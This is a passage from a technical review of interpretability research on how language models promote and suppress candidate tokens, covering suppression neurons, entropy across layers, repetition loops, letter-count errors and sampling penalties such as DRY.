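These results are relevant to two of the three explanations that McDougall and colleagues proposed, overconfidence and naive copying. The third applies only to models that use the same matrix for input and output, so it can't explain L8H9.

On the name task, the 160M model gave the wrong name a probability of only 2.4 percent just before L8H9 became active, so there was little overconfidence to correct. This evidence is weak because the head formed during training on ordinary text, where the model's predictions may have been much more confident.

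*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for a related idea, that suppression corrects an excess from earlier layers. In four fully trained Pythia models, from 410M to 2.8B, the logit lens shows the correct name's lead over the repeated name rising above its final value and then falling. Across about ten training checkpoints in each of four Pythia models, this excess broadly rose and fell with the total effect of the heads that lower the correct name.

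However, the excess depends on the measure. When Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the repeated name, its average score peaked at the final layer. They also selected heads that lower the correct name's score, while L8H9 lowers the wrong name's score. Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppressing heads in Pythia help on this task by lowering the repeated name's score, so the two groups may be studying different heads.

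The timing best fits the idea that suppressing heads correct naive copying. In a separately trained 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin found that the selected copying heads were already harmful at step 1800, the earliest checkpoint at which they tested those heads, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6000. But the order alone doesn't show that copying causes suppression to form, because copying may just be easier to learn. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) found that a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on a small set of texts first predicted repeated tokens at about 90 percent of positions, and predicted more new tokens only later. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) found an early bias towards repetition in transformers even when the training data contained almost none.

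Preventing or delaying copying during training would test more directly whether suppression can form without it. Dahiya and Blondin instead varied the training data. They trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 percent of the examples, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. In all ten runs, accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance during training. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is therefore enough to produce the early failure, although they didn't identify the heads involved.

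In two small language models trained on ordinary web text, the state at the second mention also favoured the repeated name for most of training, as in early Pythia. But neither model developed a strong preference for the correct name, so these runs reproduce the early failure but not the recovery.

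## Surveys of layers and neurons across models

In lists and in the name task, the model has to avoid a particular item. Most text contains no such item, but a model might still promote several candidates and then suppress them. If so, the late suppression in Yan and Jia's lists could be one case of something that happens at almost every token. Researchers have looked for a general pattern in the weights of single neurons and in the predictions decoded after each layer.

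### Neurons that promote

The output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP output = Σ m_i · v_i

Here v_i is the neuron's output vector, which stays fixed after training, and m_i is its activation, or how strongly it fires at the current position. Multiplying v_i by the output matrix gives one score per token, which shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that token.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, sampled neurons and asked graduate students to look at the 30 tokens each neuron promotes most. In GPT-2, the students linked 37 percent of these tokens to a recognisable concept, such as measurements or food and drink, compared with 16 percent for random vectors.

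They then studied how a token reaches the top of the ranking, using 2,000 examples from Wikipedia and a 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer, they took the ten neurons with the largest outputs and measured how much each added to one token's logit. They compared layers where the final prediction moves into first place and stays there with layers where the top candidate drops out of first place.

| Event | Highest of the ten scores | Mean | Lowest |
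|---|---|---|---|
| Final prediction takes the lead | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Leading candidate loses its place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Candidates that lose the lead have a mean score close to zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly promote candidates, so a leader usually loses its place because other candidates are promoted. But a mean near zero can also come from large positive and negative scores that cancel out, and some neurons lowered these candidates by several logits.

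In the last two layers, some of the large outputs strongly suppressed the leading candidate. The most extreme scores came from small groups of neurons, 1.7 percent of the total, that were active mostly on very short inputs or when the next token was easy to guess. The study best known for showing promotion therefore already contained signs of suppression in late layers.

Geva and colleagues chose ten neurons that promote harmless words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while banning a list of words reduced it only to 46.9 percent. Promoting some words can therefore keep a model from producing others, though here it also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

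### Neurons that suppress

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked at neurons' lowest-scoring tokens as well as their highest-scoring ones, because the highest-scoring tokens can't show what a neuron suppresses. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and looked for neurons in the first half of each network that respond to only a few tokens. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired at least 95 percent of the time when one of its tokens was the current input, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its firing.

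The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. Over 80 percent of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. For example, one detector fires on "weather" and its variants, promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues interpret this as clearing the current token out of the residual stream to make room for the next.

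These neurons respond to the current token, so they can help a model avoid writing "Beijing Beijing". They help less in a list, where other tokens separate the cities.

### Finding suppression neurons from their weights

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found another group of suppressing neurons, this time near the end of the network. They identified them from the shape of each neuron's scores over the whole vocabulary, using two statistics:

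skew = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)³

kurtosis = average of ((s − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

where s is the score for one token. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close together. It is 3 for a normal distribution. Skew shows whether the extreme scores are mostly positive or mostly negative.

The following invented neurons each act on a vocabulary of 100 tokens.

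| Type of neuron | Scores | Kurtosis | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 48 | +6.9 |
| Suppression | −1 for two tokens, 0 for the rest | 48 | −6.9 |
| Partition | +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 |

A suppression neuron's scores have high kurtosis and negative skew. One such neuron suppresses tokens containing an open parenthesis, and another suppresses years between 1700 and 2050. Partition neurons have scores with unusually high variance. One of them promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't.

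Gurnee and colleagues applied the test to five versions of GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the end. The pattern was nearly the same in all five versions, even though only about 1 percent of individual neurons had a close counterpart in the others. Five Pythia models gave largely the same result, so the pattern doesn't depend on using the same matrix to read and score tokens, as GPT-2 does.

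The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. The neuron that suppresses years, for example, is most active when a year is about to appear. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they combine with neurons that promote years to make the prediction better calibrated. They connect this with McGrath and colleagues' finding that late MLPs often suppress the leading token.

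This kind of suppression would not prevent repeats by itself. If a text has already mentioned 1970 and the next year should be 1971, a neuron that lowers every year's logit by 2 leaves the gap between those two logits unchanged.

### Four stages of processing

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) extended the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons again appeared around the middle layers and were most common about 85 percent of the way through the model. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. Both kinds were several times as dense in the Phi models as in the other two families.

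Lad and colleagues combined these counts with other measurements to propose four stages:

1. The first layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Early and middle layers build up information about meaning, with little progress towards a particular next token.
3. From about the midpoint, many components together promote plausible next tokens.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction, partly through suppression neurons.

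They also deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, swapped the last two layers. The middle layers can therefore tolerate some reordering, which suggests that promotion is spread over many layers that don't strictly depend on each other.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They note that the boundaries between stages are blurred and that particular tasks, such as recalling facts, may proceed differently. They also leave open what suppression neurons do in the last stage. These neurons might remove information the model no longer needs, make unsuitable tokens less likely, or reduce overconfidence. In some Pythia models, the prediction becomes less certain in the final layers, which fits the overconfidence explanation.

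To show that the neurons act as a group, researchers trained linear probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Probes on several neurons did better than probes on one. The single neurons that best predicted "ing" were suppression neurons, so activity in a neuron that lowers the probability of "ing" can be a good sign that "ing" is coming.

Counts based on weights alone are less reliable in newer models. GPT-2 and Pythia neurons rarely have strongly negative activations, so a neuron with negative scores normally suppresses. Llama and Mistral use gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers to get each activation. The product can be negative, which makes a suppression neuron promote instead. In the models that Yan and Jia studied, researchers would need to record activations as well as examine weights.

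### A check in looped models

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. This lets researchers test whether the late position of suppression neurons depends on passing through each layer once. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and found that the fractions at each depth tend to mirror those in ordinary models.

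Most of these models end with separate layers that run only once, and the prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in those layers. ByteDance's Ouro has no such layers, so these neurons are inside the repeated block. In its later loops, the logit lens becomes less accurate in the first layers and then recovers. Blayney and colleagues interpret this as the model turning a nearly finished prediction back into a more general state before refining it again.

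Blayney and colleagues measured the decoded predictions and found no meaningful fall in uncertainty across loops, so a looped model doesn't seem to add candidates in its early loops and remove them in its later ones. The counts can't show whether suppression changes between loops, because every loop uses the same weights.

### Entropy as a measure of how many candidates remain

Surveys of whole layers often measure uncertainty as entropy:

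H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is a token's probability and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability. If n tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, it is log₂ n bits, so it works as a rough count of the options.

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, applied the logit lens after every layer and computed the entropy of each decoded prediction. They call a rise in entropy from one layer to the next expansion, meaning that the model has more candidates, and a fall pruning. They count a token as a candidate if it is in the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability passes 60 percent. For example, if Paris has 65 percent, it is the only candidate, even if Marseille has 25 percent.

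As one of two checks on the measure, they compared changes in entropy with changes in the number of candidates, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking by either quantity gives the same order.

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.85 |

They also found that neighbouring layers share many of their candidates, so when entropy changes, the set of candidates has usually grown or shrunk rather than been replaced. These checks show that entropy is a reasonable stand-in for the number of candidates, but not that the logit lens reads the early layers correctly, because the entropy and the candidates both come from the same decoded probabilities.

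Ali and colleagues compared 12 models and found that the shape of the entropy curve across layers depends more on model family than on size. In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long plateau and drops near the end. The Llama curve looks like promotion followed by suppression, but the GPT curve has no clear period of expansion. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026), a study of six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, also reports that entropy rises and then falls with depth.

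To test whether expansion and pruning matter, Ali and colleagues skipped the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping expansion layers was also more harmful than skipping pruning layers in three of the four Gemma models, but the reverse was true in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

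The layers with the largest rises in entropy may matter for reasons other than expansion. Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer ruins a model, probably because that layer completes the representation of each token. Since entropy in Llama starts low and then climbs, the largest rise could come early, where deleting any layer is likely to do more damage. The experiment's control skipped random layers from all depths, so it doesn't separate the effect of expansion from that of position.

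### Why falling entropy need not mean suppression

If four cities are equally likely and no other token is possible, entropy is 2 bits. It falls to 0.24 bits when one city's probability rises to 97 percent and the others fall to 1 percent each. The table shows two ways this change can happen.

| | Logit of the first city | Logits of the other three | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
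| Before | 5 | 5 | 25% each | 2 bits |
| First city gains 4.57 | 9.57 | 5 | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits |
| Other three lose 4.57 | 5 | 0.43 | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 bits |

Both results would count as pruning, although no component suppressed anything in one of them. As with ranks and probabilities, only the logits distinguish the two cases.

Suppressing a repeat can even look like expansion. Suppose that Paris, already in the list, has 90 percent of the probability and Marseille and Lyon have 5 percent each, which gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. If late heads push Paris down almost to zero, the other two rise to about 50 percent each and entropy rises to about 1 bit. By Ali and colleagues' definition, the number of candidates has grown from one to two.

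Entropy can also change while the ranking of candidates stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium that has almost no direct effect on any logit but has a large output vector. When it fires strongly, it increases the normalisation scale, which shrinks all the logits together. For example, logits of 6, 5 and 4 give an entropy of 1.20 bits. If the scale doubles, they become 3, 2.5 and 2, and entropy rises to 1.47 bits. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy.

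### Early guesses and late choices

Other surveys track which tokens rank highest, which entropy does not measure. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions. Almost 80 percent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer, and early predictions of rare tokens nearly always changed.

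Gupta and colleagues use "guess-then-refine" to describe how early layers, with little context available, favor a common word such as "the" as the safest guess, and later layers replace it as more information becomes available.

The tuned lens might produce this result, because it is trained to match the final output. If a state held no information about the next token, a well-trained lens would still favour common words. Gupta and colleagues trained another lens that updated on the most frequent token 1,000 times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. They conclude that the guesses reflect the information in those layers. That could just mean that early layers contain little information about the answer. The experiment doesn't show that any component raises the logit for "the" and a later one lowers it.

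Their multiple-choice experiments more closely resemble the pattern in lists. Each prompt contained four worked examples, and the models had to answer with a letter from A to D, or with "positive" or "negative". By about halfway through the network, the valid options had moved to the top of the ranking. In the remaining layers, the models chose between them, sometimes changing which one ranked first.

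A patching experiment supports this division without relying on a lens. Gupta and colleagues copied the last position's state from a run on a sentiment question into a run on a question with lettered answers. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative". The set of options was therefore in place by those later layers, and the layer where the output changed closely matched the one the tuned lens had indicated.

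This is good evidence that a model can gather several candidates before choosing one. It is weaker evidence for suppression, because the experiments tracked ranks and final answers, not logits.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the layer at which each token of a longer factual answer first reaches the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer got there at about layer 27, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. If lists behave similarly, most of the competition between answers in late layers is between their first tokens, which Yan and Jia tracked.

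### The order in which tokens settle

A token has settled once no later layer changes its place in the ranking. Lioubashevski and colleagues found in 2024 that the top-ranked tokens settle in order of their final rank, starting with the first. Late layers can therefore still reorder the other candidates after the top token has settled.

Hu used the logit lens on nine prompts to measure when the winning token settles. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model without further training after pretraining, and its text was highly repetitive in at least one run. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may partly explain why its tokens settled earlier.

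Entropy fell in the middle of the network, before most winners had settled. Hu combines this with the earlier result to suggest that probability first concentrates on a few tokens, then the winner settles, and then the runners-up do. If so, when a model is listing cities, Paris and Marseille could share most of the probability before their order was settled. Suppressing Paris or promoting Marseille could then swap them late in the network.

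If suppression decides the order in lists, the model's prediction should settle in a later layer for the second city than for the first, because the first city would remain the top candidate until the late heads suppress it. Yan and Jia's lists would be suitable for testing this.

### What ordinary text can reveal about repeats

The surveys reasonably support a loose pattern in which middle layers assemble plausible tokens and later layers choose among them. They also show that promotion and suppression both occur near the end, with suppression neurons most common in the final layers of the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. They don't support a fixed sequence in which every model first adds candidates and then removes them. Entropy falls from the start in GPT models and sometimes rises at the end in Pythia.

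These surveys reveal much less about repeats, mainly because none of them separates tokens that have already appeared from tokens that haven't. An average over Wikipedia text mixes cases where a repeat would be wrong with cases where it would be right, such as another "the". Lists may also differ from other text, since a simple classifier could usually distinguish, from the entropy curves alone, between a model continuing a story, counting the story's words and identifying its main idea.

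The neuron counts also leave out the attention heads that read earlier answers. Without those heads, an MLP neuron can't identify Beijing as a repeat. Many known suppression neurons act on a whole class of tokens, which wouldn't be selective enough to suppress only the repeated answer.

A direct test would use pairs of list prompts that differ only in the city already given, such as Beijing or Chengdu. Researchers could record every late neuron that lowers the logit for Beijing and compare its activation in the two prompts. A neuron that helps prevent repeats should lower Beijing's logit more when Beijing is already in the list, whereas one that calibrates predictions of city names should fire about equally in both prompts, provided that the model predicts a city with equal confidence in both.

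## Repeats that get through and correct answers that are suppressed

Yan and Jia's readings come only from lists without repeats, so they can't show how a repeat gets through. It could happen in at least three ways. The invented logits below are for the second answer step, after the model has listed Paris.

| | No repeat | Suppression too weak | Promotion too strong | No other answer ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
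| Promotion of Paris | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Suppression of Paris | −6 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Final logit for Paris | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Final logit for Marseille | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The model outputs Paris in all three failures, but suppression is weaker than usual in only one of them. The model is more likely to lack an alternative late in a long list, when it is running out of answers it can recall.

The closest existing comparison of successes and failures comes from Rana's forbidden-word task, where the failures resulted more from strong promotion by the last layer's MLP than from weak suppression by that layer's attention.

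### How induction heads copy

Some of the promotion behind repeats comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie" again. The copying takes two attention layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Curie" attends to the word before it and records in the residual stream that this word was "Marie".
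2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marie" looks for positions that follow a "Marie". It attends to "Curie" and raises its logit.

Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. The head doesn't rely on facts about physicists, so it can also continue a random string that has appeared only once.

Numbered lists are prone to this kind of copying. The full stop after "2" matches the one after "1", which came just before "Paris", so an induction head could promote "Paris" again even if the model can produce many other French cities.

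### Why loops strengthen themselves

Once the model has repeated a sentence, another repeat becomes easier because the induction head has two earlier copies to match. In an invented example, a head gives each matching position an attention score of 2 and the first token of the text a score of 4. The head would add 8 logits to the repeated word if all its attention went to the matches.

| Earlier copies | Attention weight on the copies | Added to the logit |
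|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 5.8 |

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured this effect at the output of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences up to 200 times and calculated the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of the token that continues the loop. The log-odds climbed steeply over the first few repeats. By the end, they ranged from about 6 (a probability of 99.8 percent) in the model with the weakest effect to 18 in the model with the strongest. Late suppression doesn't stop a loop that has run this long, but output probabilities can't show whether the suppressing heads have stopped working or are still working and are outweighed by stronger promotion.

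### Natural and prompted loops

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, examined the attention heads. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and let it continue by greedy decoding. It fell into a loop 82 percent of the time. For each of these natural loops, they made a second prompt that contained only the looping text, written twice, and the model produced the same loop again.

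The model was confident from the first cycle with the natural prompts, but with the prompted loops it started with low confidence and became confident over the next few cycles. Under random sampling, when the prompt already contained several cycles, prompted loops mostly kept their wording, while natural prompts still led to repetition, but often of different text.

Mahaut and Franzon decoded each head's output with a trained lens to measure how much it favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported both kinds of loop, though in natural loops they became fully active only from the second cycle, once there was something to copy. In prompted loops, a few heads favoured breaking the loop, and they grew in number and strength with each cycle. In natural loops, most heads favoured continuing the loop at least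 slightly, and none significantly favoured breaking it.

In prompted loops, copying therefore seems to outweigh growing opposition, while natural loops seem to occur more because suppression is missing. Both readings are tentative. A head can count as opposing the loop just by promoting the rival token, even if it doesn't lower the repeated one. Mahaut and Franzon also didn't remove the opposing heads to see whether the loop became stronger, and they didn't measure MLPs. They selected the natural prompts because the model looped on them. Suppressing heads may have been active on the 18 percent of prompts that caused no loop, so those prompts would make a useful comparison.

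### Neurons and early layers

Hiraoka and Inui identified "repetition neurons", which fire more strongly with each cycle of a loop. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, report that this work found the neurons mainly in the middle and final layers, and that damping them can reduce repetition. The neurons therefore help to sustain loops, but this doesn't show that suppression had failed, because removing enough promotion would end a loop whether or not suppression was working.

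Zhang and colleagues looked for earlier signs in loops that an attacker triggers with an altered image or text, mostly in models that process both. For each layer, they compared what attention and the MLP wrote at matching points in successive cycles. They then looked for the layer where the differences were small relative to those in ordinary outputs and stayed similar over the next few layers. For the attacks, this layer was always between 0 and 3, compared with 9 to 18 for ordinary outputs. Text with legitimate repetition followed the ordinary pattern, so the early signal isn't simply a response to repeated words.

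An experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they ended with a suffix that triggers a loop. It restored selected entries of the first layer's residual stream to their values from the run without the suffix.

| Prompt | Change to the first layer | Outputs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| With the suffix | None | 100% |
| With the suffix | Selected entries restored | 20% |
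| With the suffix | As many random entries restored | 60% |
| Without the suffix | Selected entries changed to match the attack | 0% |

The selected entries matter for these loops, but changing them isn't enough to start one. The model may recover simply because the first layer's state still largely represents the input, so restoring it partly deletes the suffix that caused the loop. Zhang and colleagues' experiments track changes in the residual stream and the resulting outputs, not the logits of repeated tokens. They show that an attack changes the residual stream long before the late layers, but not whether late suppression then fails or is outweighed by stronger copying.

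### When more copies make a word less likely

Repeating a word more times doesn't always make a model more likely to predict it. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times in prompts and measured its probability at two positions. Immediately after the block of copies, a position Wang tested in three models, the noun became more likely as the copies increased, then levelled off. At the end of a new sentence following the block, its probability rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it averaged 22.3 percent after three copies and 6.5 percent after 30.

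Wang reports a fall at this second position in all 13 models tested, but the main measure would almost always show one. For each noun, it subtracts the probability at 30 copies from the highest probability at any number of copies. The difference can't be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive for many nouns. The average curves are better evidence. They peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models, though some then fell only slightly.

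The second position is more like a list, where other words separate the answers. The fall could be due to late suppression of the noun or to weaker copying, since Wang found that each copy receives less attention as copies are added. Telling these explanations apart would require a breakdown of the logit by component. The result also applies mostly to words repeated many times, while a list normally contains each answer only once. In 11 of the 13 models, the average probability after a single copy was still below its peak.

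### Repetition in the training text

A model may also repeat itself because its training text was repetitive. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) summarises the main evidence, which comes from experiments by Li and colleagues (2023). Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the models' output. To test whether the link was causal, they dropped attention to repetitive words during training. Because they changed the training, their experiments are better evidence about the origin of repetition than measurements of finished models.

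Explanations based on the training text and on the heads can both be right. Vera Zúñiga cites work in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. Repetitive text could also make a model less likely to form suppressing heads, since a repeat would more often be the right prediction. Training on such text could therefore strengthen copying, weaken suppression, or both, and a higher repetition rate in the output doesn't show which of these happened.

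Vera Zúñiga also tested whether models trained on the same text loop to the same extent. The test started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the model's top prediction, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. In Pythia-160M, 43 percent of the starts ended in a token that the model then repeated forever, compared with 5 percent in GPT-Neo-125M, a transformer of similar size. The larger GPT-Neo models usually reached a newline, as Pythia did, but unlike Pythia they didn't keep repeating it.

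So something besides the training text and model size must matter, though the two families also differ in other ways, such as their training schedules. The test also uses only two tokens of context. Adding nine more can change the result, so the test can't predict how a model will behave in the middle of a list.

### How often models repeat list items

Chen and Wang also counted duplicates in ordinary use. They gave five small open models 24 prompts for structured output, such as lists, tables and JSON records, and generated 15 outputs per prompt with recommended or standard sampling settings.

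| Model | Duplicates among items produced | Requested items delivered | Outputs with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 34.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 66.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 44.6% | 1.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | 44.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% |

The duplicate rates include both isolated repeats and loops, which can fill an output with copies of one item. These rates come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and frontier models may have much lower ones.

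*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured loops in larger commercial models, but not duplicate items. It tested models on 700 calculations and puzzles designed to provoke loops. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 6.7 percent of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7.4 percent, and neither looped on two standard sets of difficult questions. Newer models have since replaced both. The highest rate on the 700 problems was 62 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model.

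In another open reasoning model, Duan and colleagues found that sentences began to cycle through the same few meanings before they repeated the same words. A head that lowers the logits of words already in the text could easily fail to suppress the repetition at this stage, because the wording is still changing.

### Letter counts that models encode but don't report

Late suppression could also cause the opposite error, in which a model suppresses a correct answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this happens when models count letters. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing.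 Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

Yet linear probes could read the correct count from the state at the end of the word with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers. They worked even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy stayed below 80 percent at the last position, where the model predicts the count.

To find where the right answer loses, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens through the network and measured

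gap = p(the model's answer) − p(the right answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last attention layer and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the late growth came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the right count.

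However, the gap compares probabilities, so it also grows when a late layer only raises the logit for the wrong answer. Datta and colleagues measured the gap only where the model was wrong, which makes growth even more likely because the wrong answer has to finish ahead in those cases. Qwen answers 1 almost regardless of the word, so a late layer that always promotes 1 would seem to suppress the right count when that count is 2 or 3, and to help when it is 1. Measuring the gap between fixed answers, such as 1 and 3, on all the prompts would show whether the layer promotes a default answer or suppresses whichever answer is correct.

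The patching experiment avoids some of these problems. Datta and colleagues paired each prompt with a version that had a different word or letter, copied states from the original run into the altered run, and measured

share restored = (D with the copied state − D altered) / (D original − D altered)

where D is the logit for the original prompt's right count minus the average logit of the two leading alternatives. A negative share means that the copied state works against the right count. No single head carried much of the letter information to the last position. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head in layer 32 had a share of about −10 to −15 percent, and Datta and colleagues cite it as support for suppression in the final layer. But the model has 36 layers, so this isn't the last attention layer that the lens had identified.

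The patching also used only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the original prompt, so the head's opposing effect was not strong enough to reverse that preference. The head might lower whichever count is ahead, like the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues found, which reduce the model's confidence even in correct answers.

A probe may decode a count that the model was not about to give. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words, which rules out memorised answers, but a state can contain information that later layers never use. The state at the end of "apple" may hold a rough record of the word's spelling, and a probe can learn to extract the number of p's from it. One check would be to probe for the number of l's in a prompt that asks about p's. If that works just as well, the probe is getting the count from the spelling rather than from an answer that the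 model has worked out.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the count never passes properly from the internal representation into the output probabilities. If so, the model didn't promote the right count, and the late layers had little to suppress. One could test for suppression by removing the late components and checking whether the model counts better, beyond the gain from answering 1 less often. The present evidence fits a simpler account, in which the model has some information about the spelling, fails to turn it into a count, and gives a default answer instead.

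### Penalties applied during sampling

The software that runs a model can also discourage repeats from outside, by changing the logits after the last layer. The most common method, the repetition penalty, applies this rule to every token that has already appeared:

new logit = logit / θ, if the logit is positive

new logit = logit × θ, if the logit is negative

With θ = 1.2, a logit of 6 becomes 5 and a logit of −6 becomes −7.2. Relative to unpenalized tokens, the first token becomes 2.7 times less likely and the second becomes 3.3 times less likely.

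The strength of the penalty depends on where zero falls on the model's logit scale. Adding 12 to every logit changes no probabilities, but it turns a logit of 6 into 18. Dividing by a penalty of 1.2 then lowers that logit by 3, to 15, instead of by 1. Two related methods subtract instead: a presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears.

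All of these penalties also lower the scores of tokens that should recur, such as "of", line breaks and the full stop after each list number. After "The Devil Wears Prada", they make a model less likely to write "The Iron Lady", because both titles start with "The". Copy suppression is more selective. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small acts mainly on words that the model is about to repeat and has little effect on function words.

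Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, measured how suppressing repeats affects accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 92.1 percent without a penalty and 88.4 percent with the repetition penalty. When they instead banned every repeated sequence of a fixed length, it solved 81.2 percent.

#### The DRY sampler

Weidmann and colleagues' own method, DRY, penalises repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. For each candidate, it checks whether the most recent tokens also appear earlier in the text, followed by that candidate. If the match is n tokens long and n is at least 2, the default settings subtract

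penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2)

A match of two tokens lowers the candidate's logit by 0.8, a match of five by 4.3 and a match of seven by 13.1. To protect formatting, matches can't extend across "breakers", which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks.

In tests without a penalty, three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens at 12.4 percent of steps. The rate fell to 8.3 percent with the repetition penalty and 6.5 percent with DRY. Penalising random tokens as often as DRY intervenes lowered the rate only to 12.1 percent, so DRY's benefit depends on matching sequences. With DRY, Llama-3-70B-Instruct still solved 92.0 percent of the GSM8K problems.

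DRY is poorly suited to preventing the first duplicate in a list. After "1. Paris 2.", only the full stop matches the text before "Paris", and a match that short gets no penalty. With a longer title, DRY acts only after the repeat has begun. If the first item starts with "The Devil" and the model has written "2. The", the full stop and "The" match the first item, so "Devil" loses 0.8 logits. The penalty grows with each repeated word, so the model may invent a new ending for the title. Internal suppression can act before the first token of the repeat because it can use the whole list and the model's own prediction.

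#### DRY's blind spot

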